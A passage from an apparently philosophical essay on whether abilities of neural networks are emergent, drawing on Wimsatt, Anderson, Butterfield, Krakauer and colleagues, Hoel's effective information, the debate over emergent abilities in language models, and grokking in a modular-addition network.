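Explanation has almost the opposite effect on emergence in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's blog post *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*. The post discusses conceptual emergence, which occurs when we have to introduce a different way of representing something in order to understand it. His example is a convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition. Such networks at first seemed to be good candidates for emergence because each layer depends on the one before but has new representations of its own.

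Researchers then found ways to translate the activity inside these networks back into images. The first layer takes in pixels and represents edges, the next represents combinations of edges, and so on until the network can classify the whole picture. Humphreys concludes that this compositionality, in which each representation is built from simpler ones, "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring". He leaves open whether the representations researchers see are partly artefacts of the translation.

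However, composition includes arrangement. A horizontal edge and a vertical edge can form an L, a T or a cross, depending on where they meet. A part of the network that responds only to L-shaped corners has to respond to the positions of the edges as well as their presence. Being a corner therefore fails Wimsatt's first test. The meaning of a sentence, the most familiar example of compositionality, fails it too, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

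Composition is thus an instance of organisation, and it is evidence for emergence in Wimsatt's sense. It is evidence against emergence in Broad's sense, because we can work out what the whole represents from the parts and their arrangement. Humphreys' remark is reasonable if the network seemed emergent because nobody could see how one layer led to the next. He also says in a reply to a reader that a lack of compositionality would not by itself establish emergence.

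It is less clear that compositionality rules out conceptual emergence as Humphreys defines it. Nanda and colleagues showed how the modular-addition network's neurons combine to represent positions on circles. But to understand the network, they had to describe it in terms of frequencies and rotations, which do not appear in a list of its weights. This description seems to be a different way of representing the network, even though each rotation is a combination of neurons' activations.

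### Is almost everything emergent?

The main objection to Wimsatt's notion is that it applies to nearly everything. He says himself that little passes all four tests except conserved physical quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. An untrained network's meaningless output counts as emergent, because rearranging the connections would change it. If the modular-addition network had memorised a table of answers, its ability to give them would also have been emergent.

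Burnston warns that a weak notion of emergence should not include trivial properties such as being five stones in a box. Wimsatt can exclude this property if the stones stay in the box, because rearranging them does not change their number. But he has to include the stability of a pile of the same stones. He concedes that critics could fairly call his notion "very weak", and replies that it matches how scientists he knows classify particular cases.

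So the removal argument fails in Wimsatt's sense of "emergent", but its defender gives up little by admitting this, because the network's ability to add is emergent in the same way as the stability of a pile of rocks. The admission does count against the claim that a network is nothing but a collection of weights, if that claim means that the arrangement of the weights makes no difference. Wimsatt thinks that such "nothing but" claims are justified only for aggregative properties. He also points out that being able to do sums does not make a machine a mere aggregate.

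Wimsatt cares less about whether a property is called emergent than about which tests it fails, for which parts, and by how much. Knowing this can help researchers choose a useful way to divide a system. In the modular-addition network, the five circles' contributions to the scores simply add up, so it is convenient to treat the circles as parts.

The circles' contributions also depend on the rest of the network. Wimsatt discusses the mistake of overlooking a similar dependence among genes. Some genes seem to contribute independently to a trait such as the amount of pigment in the eye, but they can do so only in an organism with eyes, which many other genes have to work together to produce. Likewise, the circles' contributions favour the right answer only because the attention heads and neurons have already combined the two numbers.

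## Emergence as a simpler description at a higher level

A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules. If we seal it in a rigid container and warm it from 20 °C to 50 °C, the pressure rises by about 10%. We can predict this from the temperatures alone, without knowing where any molecule is or how fast it is moving. Many physicists call such behaviour emergent because a few large-scale variables predict it and most of the microscopic detail makes no difference.

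In *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, the physicist Sean Carroll gives the example of tossing a crumpled ball of paper and catching it. To predict where it will land, we need to know little more than how its centre of mass is moving and whether it is windy. People could make such predictions long before anyone knew about atoms.

This notion is nearly the reverse of Bedau's, on which behaviour is emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it. It also differs from Wimsatt's, because temperature is a standard higher-level variable even though swapping two of a gas's molecules doesn't change it.

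### Deducing something new

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, gave the classic defence of higher-level science. He accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows these laws can reconstruct the rest of science from them. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they did so. Anderson thought that each level of complexity requires new concepts, and that finding them is as fundamental as any other research.

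His main example is broken symmetry. The laws that govern molecules treat left and right alike, with exceptions too small to matter here. An ammonia molecule shows this symmetry by turning itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, which has about 40 atoms, keeps the same handedness, so it has less symmetry than the laws that govern it. The symmetry survives only on average. When chemists synthesise sugar from simpler ingredients, they get as many left-handed molecules as right-handed ones.

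Networks that learn modular addition are a loosely similar case. The task treats all frequencies alike, but each trained network ends up using only a few. Someone who knew only the task and the training algorithm could not predict which ones.

Anderson expected synthesis, building up from the parts to the whole, to be "all but impossible", though he thought analysis of the whole into its parts could be fruitful. Mechanistic interpretability is analysis in this sense, so on his view its success is not evidence against emergence. Carroll raises the same issue when he asks whether a behaviour stops being emergent once somebody derives it. He and Achyuth Parola try to avoid the problem by classifying kinds of emergence without subjective words such as "novel" and "surprising".

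The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield keeps the word "novel" and argues that we can deduce novel behaviour. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to a comparison class, often the system's parts. Behaviour is novel if we cannot define it in terms of the comparison class, or if it has striking features that the comparison class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same under different assumptions about that class. He understands reduction as deduction, much as Nagel did.

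These definitions seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no new content to its premises. Butterfield's companion paper, *Less is Different* (2011), resolves the conflict by letting some quantity, such as the number of parts, grow without limit. One of his examples goes back to Henri Poincaré's analysis of roulette. Suppose a badly made wheel is more likely to stop late in a turn than early, with the likelihood rising steadily from zero. If the first half of the wheel is red and the second half black, red will come up 25% of the time. If the wheel has 36 alternating red and black pockets, the first of them red, the figure is 48.6%. It approaches 50% as the number of pockets grows.

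The same happens with any other smooth bias, so the equal chances are robust. They are also novel compared with the behaviour of a wheel with only a few pockets, yet we can deduce them. Butterfield adds that a weaker form of the emergent behaviour occurs before the limit, and that only this form is physically real. No wheel has infinitely many pockets, but 36 are enough to make the chances nearly equal.

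The explanation of modular addition has a similar structure. In networks closely related to ours, the neurons together approximate the cosine needed for the scores, and infinitely many neurons could compute it exactly. A few hundred neurons together add almost perfectly, although no single neuron can add. Simpler networks can still add when researchers replace ReLU with various other functions. So the ability to add is plausibly novel and robust relative to the individual neurons, and therefore emergent by Butterfield's definition, even though we can deduce it.

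Butterfield does not count every useful choice of variables as emergence. Scientists constantly look for variables that are few in number or easy to calculate with, and he thinks this practice extends well beyond cases of novel and robust behaviour.

### What Krakauer and colleagues require

In a 2026 article in a Royal Society journal, Krakauer and colleagues apply the physicists' notion of emergence to language models. They require at least a coarse-graining, a description that treats many small-scale states as one. It must be shorter than the detailed description and still predict what the system will do. It must also "screen off" the details, meaning that once we know the large-scale variables, knowing individual weights and activations adds nothing essential to the prediction.

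They say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation, which allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as when water freezes, and its new organisation allows a new description.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
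- **Novel bases:** the system acquires a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that come from one task help with different tasks.

Neither good performance nor abrupt improvement is enough to show emergence. A model may answer correctly because it has memorised similar examples or found a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A computer program may be useless until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but this does not make its success emergent.

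Krakauer and colleagues give a further reason to look inside language models, based on where a system's complexity comes from. In a gas or a crystal, complex behaviour arises from many simple, similar parts following simple rules. The researchers call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Organisms, economies and language models take in a great deal of structured information from their surroundings, so any emergence in them is "knowledge-in". Training adjusts each of a model's weights individually, and might in effect program an ability into the model piece by piece. In the extreme case, the model would contain a counterpart for every detail of its data and would need no coarse-graining. Nobody can rule this out by testing the model's answers.

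Krakauer and colleagues would therefore accept evidence from inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a compressed model of the data. But another study concluded that this representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation to predict legal moves, so they leave open whether the ability is emergent.

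Krakauer and colleagues are more confident about unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks. As a network gets larger, its error on new data may fall, rise and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the weights changed from one type to another where the error peaked. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because a new internal organisation accompanied the improvement. The rise and fall of the error would not be enough on its own, since simple linear regression can produce it too.

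Overall, they judge the evidence for emergent abilities in language models to be suggestive but incomplete. They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which uses a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it cannot draw analogies between them or adapt them to new purposes.

By this standard, a mechanistic explanation can establish emergence. To show that an ability is emergent, researchers must find the higher-level variables inside the network and show that the network uses them.

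### Do the five frequencies qualify?

In the modular-addition network, the obvious higher-level variables are the positions on the five circles. Each position has two coordinates, so ten numbers replace the activations of 512 neurons. These numbers predict the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues' ablations also showed that the network cannot add without them and that, once they are fixed, most of the remaining detail in the activations does not affect the answers.

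The network therefore seems to satisfy the conditions of compression and novel bases. Krakauer and colleagues mention frequency space, in general terms, as an example of something that can emerge. It is less clear that the network satisfies the condition of generalisation. It can add pairs that were not in its training data, but the condition requires success in qualitatively different situations, and this network can only add modulo 113.

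Krakauer and colleagues say that they would "hardly describe the behavior as emergent" if extensive training had programmed it. The researchers trained this network for a single task, so one might object that training programmed it to add. The objection applies less to the circles, because nobody specified that the network should use frequencies. Training rewarded correct answers, and a memorised table would have given those for every training pair. Learning or evolution also produced one of Krakauer and colleagues' own examples of knowledge-in emergence, the way neurons in the visual system respond to patterns of light.

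They propose to use the word "emergence" only for successful performance together with the new coarse-grained representations that produce it. On this proposal, the network's ability to add is emergent because it depends on the circles. The ability of a network that gave the same answers from a memorised table would not be emergent.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a method for checking whether a network really implements a higher-level algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm, propose which activations correspond to each of its variables, and then intervene on both. Let τ be the rule that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. For each intervention on the network and the matching intervention on the algorithm, the results must agree:

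τ(network's state after its intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention.

Suppose someone proposes that Claude adds by the schoolbook method. This algorithm has a variable for the carried digit, which is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 31 + 52. Researchers would look for activations that represent the carried digit, copy them from the run on 36 + 59 into the run on 31 + 52, and see whether the answer changed from 83 to 93. If no activations behaved like this, the proposal would fail the test, even though the schoolbook method gives the right answers.

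We can design a similar test for the modular-addition network, which answers 37 when given 100 and 50, and answers 50 when given 20 and 30. Suppose we copy the ten circle coordinates from the run on 20 and 30 into the run on 100 and 50, and leave the rest of the neurons' activity unchanged. If the network uses the rotation algorithm, its answer should change from 37 to 50. The ablation results suggest that it would, because the scores depend almost entirely on those ten numbers.

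A higher-level intervention can be ambiguous if it can be carried out in several ways. For instance, raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol rises. Similarly, many patterns of activity across 512 neurons give the same positions on the circles. These positions are good causal variables only if all the patterns lead to nearly the same answer. Averaging over the patterns could hide large differences in the answers they lead to.

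### Effective information

Causal abstraction tests whether a higher-level description fits a system. Erik Hoel (2016) goes further in *When the map is better than the territory* and claims that such a description can capture a system's causal structure better than a complete description of its smallest parts. If he is right, higher levels would have the causal role that Kim's exclusion argument threatens to take away.

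Hoel compares levels by their effective information (EI). To calculate it, we imagine setting a system to each of its n states equally often and ask how much each setting tells us about the next state. If Pᵢ gives the probabilities of the next states after we set state i, and P̄ is the average of all these distributions, then

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much Pᵢ differs from the average. EI is highest if each state always leads to a different successor. It is zero if all states lead to the same successor, or if each leads to every state with equal probability.

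*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) uses an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three with equal probability. Once in state 4, it always stays there.

| State we set | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits |
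| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Average of all four | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |

The effective information is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the remaining state B, then A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The average distribution is half A and half B, so each state differs from it by log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the effective information is 1 bit. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) gives the same figures and a gain of 0.19 bits. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

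Grouping states can increase EI because EI depends on both the number of states and how reliably they lead to distinct successors. With four states, the maximum EI is 2 bits, but the detailed description reaches only 41% of this because states 1, 2 and 3 lead to one another at random. The grouped description has only two states, so its maximum is 1 bit, which it reaches in full. Hoel points out that EI can also increase without randomness, if several states lead to the same successor. This matters for neural networks because the forward pass of a network like ours is deterministic.

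### Aaronson's objection and Hoel's reply

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the gain comes entirely from how Hoel assigns probabilities. If we set each of the four original states equally often, the system starts in A three times as often as in B. But after the grouping, Hoel sets A and B equally often. If we keep the original proportions, the grouped system has ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, the same as before the grouping. More generally, anyone who knows the detailed state can work out which group it belongs to, so a description in terms of groups can never improve predictions of the future.

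Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson has misunderstood the theory. The probabilities in EI describe an experiment that tests every state equally, not how often a system is in each state. Hoel defends this choice on the ground that it leaves nothing out and includes as much experimental information as possible. In a 2016 article, he compares it to a randomised trial, in which doctors may give a drug to half the patients to find out what it does, even if hardly anyone takes it outside the trial. Aaronson read an earlier five-page response from Hoel and stood by his objection.

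Hoel's reply justifies testing all states equally at any one level. It defends the comparison between levels less well, because testing all states equally means running a different experiment at each level. An experimenter at the lower level could set state 4 half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time, and would also get 1 bit. Hoel connects his theory with channel capacity, the most information that a communication channel can carry with the best choice of inputs. In this example the capacity is 1 bit at both levels. Grouping the states only lets an experimenter reach that capacity with equal probabilities.

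A gain from grouping therefore requires groups of unequal size. In modular addition the groups are all the same size, because each of the 113 answers is correct for exactly 113 pairs of numbers. If we choose among all 12,769 pairs with equal probability, the pair gives us log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits of information about the correct answer. If we group the pairs by their sum modulo 113 and choose among the 113 groups with equal probability, we again get 6.8 bits. This grouping discards everything about a pair except what determines the answer, yet the information does not increase. So a higher-level description can be very useful without any causal emergence in Hoel's sense.

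*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, finds that Hoel's higher-level interventions are often ambiguous. Hoel allows a group to contain states that behave differently and defines an intervention on the group as an average over them, so the intervention's effect may depend on which state we set. The critique adds that the result can depend on whether we leave out a variable before or after grouping states. Hoel's later version of the theory, presented in *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (2025), divides causation among several levels.

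### Measuring emergence during training

Researchers have also tried to measure emergence in networks as they learn. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, studied a recurrent network, in which the activity at each step depends on the step before. It had 500 units with random connections that stayed fixed. The researchers trained a layer of ten units that read from the other 500, so that the network could predict the next input in sequences from chaotic systems. They then asked whether the learned representation V predicts its own future better than the individual units Xⁱ do:

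Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the mutual information between the representation and its own next state, and the sum adds up the mutual information between each unit and that next state. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence by this criterion.

Ψ fell during about the first ten passes through the training data and then rose, completing half of its rise by about the fortieth pass. The researchers also trained networks with 100 different settings of the fixed part, such as the strength of its connections, and scored how little the learned representation revealed about those settings, where 1 means nothing detectable. This score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the increase in about the first eight passes. So the networks became less dependent on the details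 of their fixed parts well before Ψ recovered.

When the researchers scrambled the order of the correct predictions, or took them from a different sequence, Ψ fell as before but did not recover, and the other score rose only to about 0.85. The later changes therefore seem to come from learning how the inputs develop over time.

However, Ψ stayed negative throughout, so the experiment did not show that the representation was emergent by this criterion. The negative values do not rule out emergence either, because the sum can count the same information many times. If 500 units all carry the same bit, the sum is 500 bits, although the units together carry only one. Rajpal and Goodman correct for information shared by pairs of units, but not for information shared by larger groups, and they interpret only the changes in Ψ.

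*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (Truong, 2026) comes closer to the test case, with 111 training runs on modular arithmetic for seven primes between 23 and 97. Truong claims to prove that a network's final representation has more effective information than the lower level. The proof depends on special assumptions, and the experiments support the gain only indirectly, through a lower bound that Truong calculates from variation in the training curves. That variation reflects the course of training, whereas Hoel's measure compares two descriptions of the same system. The paper is therefore weak evidence that finished networks are causally emergent.

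### Do the variables belong to the network or the analyst?

If researchers choose the higher-level variables, emergence may seem to depend on how they describe the network. Butterfield concedes that people may disagree about the appropriate comparison class and about what counts as striking. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether Hoel's causal emergence is genuinely causal or emergent, and relates it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. For Dennett, roughly, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Although people choose which patterns to look for, whether a shorter description works depends on the data.

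The analyst chooses some features of the circles, such as where the angles start and in which direction they increase. Changing these would not change the network's answers. Similarly, geographers chose to run zero longitude through Greenwich, but the Earth's rotation determines where the poles are. In the network, the trained weights determine which combinations of neurons affect the scores, and at which frequencies.

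The analyst also chooses how to translate between the two levels. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, it can do the computation that we attribute to the network. For example, suppose an untrained network has a different pattern of activity for every pair of numbers. We could write a table that maps each pattern to the correct sum and claim that the network "represents" sums. The circle coordinates avoid this problem because they are fixed weighted sums of the neurons' activations, and such a simple translation could not perform modular addition by itself. The network's final weights also use these weighted sums to compute the scores, which is better evidence that the variables belong to the network than the fact that they help us understand it.

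Different higher-level descriptions may still fit the same network. For networks that do addition, researchers have proposed descriptions based on clocks, pizzas and the Chinese remainder theorem. We can use experiments to choose between descriptions that make different predictions. Descriptions that differ only in their level of detail may all be correct, just as we can describe a gas by its temperature or by the distribution of its molecules' speeds.

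So the five frequencies were probably part of the network before Nanda and colleagues found them, and the ability that depends on them was already emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. Premise 2 of the removal argument is then false, because the full explanation is the evidence for emergence. If the frequencies were only a product of the researchers' description, the ability would have become emergent when they found that description, which is the opposite of what the removal argument claims.

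## Emergence as sudden or unpredicted ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collected dozens of examples. One was a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got nearly all of them wrong, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA improved similarly, but only at 68 billion weights.

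When AI researchers call an ability emergent, they roughly mean that it appeared suddenly or was not predicted. They are comparing models with one another, whereas philosophers compare a whole with its parts. Krakauer and colleagues therefore do not count a sudden improvement as emergence unless it comes with a new internal organisation.

### Rival definitions

Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. But an ability can be absent from smaller models and still be predictable. A three-metre ladder does not reach a five-metre roof and a six-metre ladder does, and anyone who measured the roof could have predicted that. They also described a typical curve, on which performance stays near chance up to a critical size and then rises steeply. An ability can be absent from smaller models without appearing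 this suddenly in larger ones.

The critical size can also change. At first, training models to follow instructions seemed to work only for those with at least 68 billion weights. Other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion, and OpenAI then trained a 1.3-billion-weight model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion weights, while GPT-3 was near chance with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues accept that size is not the only factor. An ability can therefore be emergent in one family of models and not in another, or stop being emergent when someone finds a better way to train small models.

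By 2023 the word had several other meanings. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found researchers using it for properties that a model has without explicit training, and also for properties that it learned from its training data, which is nearly the opposite. Others followed Wei and colleagues, or required the ability to appear suddenly and unpredictably. The modular-addition network shows how much the choice matters:

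| Meaning of "emergent" | Is the network's ability to add emergent? |
|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | One network alone cannot tell us |
| Appears suddenly | Yes, during training |
| Nobody trained the network for it | No, although nobody specified the circles |
| The network learned it from data | Yes |

Rogers and Luccioni criticise all these usages. If "emergent" means "learned from data", they suggest saying "learned". If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant, that would have to be checked, and they knew of no adequate way to do so. If it means that the developers did not know what the data contained, they object that training a language model is an expensive way to find out what is on the web. For example, it is unsurprising that ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, because many records of chess games are online.

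They also think that the philosophers' notion does apply to language models, because nobody can yet use a model's weights to explain what the model encodes. They add that this is equally true of much simpler networks. Their reason depends on the lack of an explanation, so progress in interpretability could remove it. Explanation isn't part of any of the four meanings in the table.

The older usage survives, usually with an objection attached. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Wei and colleagues' definition and adds that the abilities appear suddenly, but reports that others dispute the suddenness. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the term to models that reason at length before answering. It also raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. Barez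 and colleagues use the word more loosely when they say that, in early studies of language networks, interpretable structure could "emerge without explicit supervision", which implies neither a large model nor a sudden change.

### Jumps that come from the marking

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and an examiner accepts it only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

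| Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The model in the first row gets half the tokens right but would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability. Between the second row and the last, single-token accuracy rises by 18 percentage points and the test score by 71.

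Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many published jumps arise in this way. They admit that a model's errors on different tokens are not independent, but their predictions still matched the results well. They tested models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers seemed to jump when they required the whole answer to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

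They also examined the cases of emergence that others had claimed in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, which gave credit only for matching the answer exactly or for giving the correct option the highest probability. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small networks trained to reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but when they instead counted the photographs with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

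In cases like these, the researchers have explained away the suddenness but not the ability, since the larger model does add better than the smaller one. The improvement may also be predictable, because anyone who knows how accuracy on single tokens is improving can calculate the test score. Schaeffer and colleagues did not look inside any model, so their argument cannot provide the mechanistic explanation that the removal argument needs. They also say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, so the congressional committee's word "debunked" is too strong. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

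One defence of the jumps is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the jump is then a property of the measure, not of language models, since Schaeffer and colleagues produced one in a very simple network. Both points seem right, because a model can suddenly become useful while its underlying skill improves gradually.

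Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of marking in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to correct answers increased with model size while the marks stayed near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps. For problems with several steps, partial credit does not explain why models start to get the individual steps right, and some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no steps to mark. Schaeffer and colleagues can answer the second point, because the usual mark for multiple-choice questions is all-or-nothing.

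### Jumps that remain

A better test is whether a jump still appears when researchers change the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it recorded two continuous measures: the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. All three began to improve only after the model's loss on its general training text fell below a certain level.

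They therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their result is good evidence against the view that every jump comes from how answers are scored. It does not show that the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic were real, and a curve that is flat and then starts to rise may still rise gradually.

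*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This makes it harder to attribute the abruptness to the choice of measure. But word length and vocabulary describe the text a model writes, so they do not identify what changed inside it.

In one case, the mechanism implies a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes the retrieval problem, a reasoning task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested something similar for any task whose steps depend on one another. For instance, finding out where a book's author was born requires first finding out who the author is. If each layer can carry out only one step, a model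 with one layer cannot complete both.

The mechanism here explains why smaller models lack the ability, which confirms that the ability is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. But it also makes the threshold predictable, because anyone who knows how many layers the task needs can tell which models will fail. The ability therefore lacks the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues attributed to emergent abilities. It is not known how many abilities of large language models have thresholds of this kind.

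### Many abilities or one?

Most of the tests that Wei and colleagues discuss use few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question. A model that picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its weights is doing in-context learning. Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that in-context learning is responsible for most of the supposedly emergent abilities. According to Rogers and Luccioni, Lu and colleagues reached this conclusion for 18 language models.

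If Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning explains how a model can unscramble words, transliterate phonetic symbols and answer questions in Persian. The model should then not be credited with a separate new ability for each task, just as a traveller who orders lunch in ten countries with a phrasebook has not learned ten languages. Their account does not deny that the model succeeds at these tasks.

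In-context learning is also one of the abilities that people first called emergent, so the objection replaces many claims of emergence with one. Rogers and Luccioni quote an earlier description of GPT-3's in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". They cite evidence that this ability, too, depends on the training data, since it seems to appear only when the data contain sequences with a similar structure. The objection also doesn't explain why small models fail when given the same examples. Wei and colleagues can accept that in-context learning accounts for most of their cases, because their definition does not require the abilities to be independent of one another.

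### A circuit that grew before the jump

A jump can also be real and have a cause that had been growing for some time. Grokking is a well-studied example, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. The modular-addition network does this. Nanda and colleagues used the finished circuit to find out what had happened during training, and distinguished three phases:

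| Rounds of training | Phase | Error on new pairs | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | The network memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | High | The rotation circuit grows and gradually takes over the training pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

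They used two measures to see the middle phase. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the scores that belong to the five frequencies and depend on a + b, plus a constant, and measured the error. This shows how well the network would do with the circuit alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing them should do little harm to memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, but would ruin answers that come from the circuit.

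From round 1,400 to round 9,400, the ordinary error hardly changed on either the training pairs or the new ones. But the excluded loss rose, which means the network increasingly depended on the circuit for answers it had already been getting right. The restricted loss also began to fall. The circuit had been growing for thousands of rounds before the network could answer new pairs.

The circuit did not help with new pairs earlier because the network's scores also include a contribution from the memorised answers, which is only noise on a new pair. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 2 points ahead of a particular wrong one, while the noise favours the wrong one by 3. The network then answers incorrectly. If the circuit's lead grows to 2.6 and the noise shrinks to 2.4, the network answers correctly, although neither has changed much. When this happens for thousands of pairs at about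 the same time, accuracy jumps.

The noise shrinks because of weight decay, which steadily reduces the size of the weights. These networks need weight decay to generalise. The circuit can produce the training answers with smaller weights than the memorised table can, so training gradually removes the table. With less weight decay, the jump comes much later. If a network sees enough of the pairs during training, its errors on training pairs and new pairs fall together, without a delay.

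This jump differs from the ones that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss because the loss on new pairs, a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly. Replacing an all-or-nothing score with a finer one would therefore not have revealed the circuit's gradual growth. The researchers had to know what the circuit was before they could separate its contribution from the rest.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of a mechanism, followed by the removal of memorised answers, rather than a sudden shift. The circuit did strengthen gradually, but the removal was fairly abrupt. The network's weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during this cleanup, which is also when their total size fell most sharply. The explanation doesn't make the ability or the jump any less real. At round 5,000 the network could not add most new pairs, and at round 14,000 it could.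 The explanation does show that the network was changing between those rounds, when nothing had seemed to be happening.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) interpret similar evidence differently in *Grokking*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. After 1,000 steps, the attention heads that mattered for the answers were scattered across all the layers. After 100,000, they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and bypassing the heads in layers 16 to 31 made almost no difference. A measure of the weights' complexity also fell steeply. The researchers concluded that the network learns to generalise in a "discontinuous leap" rather than gradually.

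They compare the attention heads at only four points: 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a sudden change from a steady one over thousands of steps. They also report that the weights were already becoming simpler while accuracy stayed flat, which fits gradual growth better than a sudden change.

### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. The loss would therefore have been hard to use as an early warning, although it began to fall well before the network could answer new pairs. At round 5,000 of the first such experiment, nobody would have known that the network was building circles, and even someone who guessed this would have had 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56.

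A researcher who has already studied one finished network is better able to predict a jump in the next. The next network will probably use different frequencies, but the researcher can look for the ones that are growing and calculate the restricted loss for those. If that loss is falling while the error on new pairs stays high, a jump is probably coming. Predicting when it will happen would be harder. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general account of how far the circuit must develop before the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues complain that most studies of grokking describe it without predicting it.

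An easier way to predict the jump is to train several networks in the same way and see when it usually happens. Someone who has done this can expect a jump at around 10,000 rounds without knowing anything about circles. If "emergent" means "unpredicted", a behaviour can therefore stop being emergent without being explained, and explaining the finished network may not be enough to make the behaviour predictable. On this definition, emergence also depends on who is predicting and what they have already seen, much as it depends on the available theory in Hempel and Oppenheim's account.

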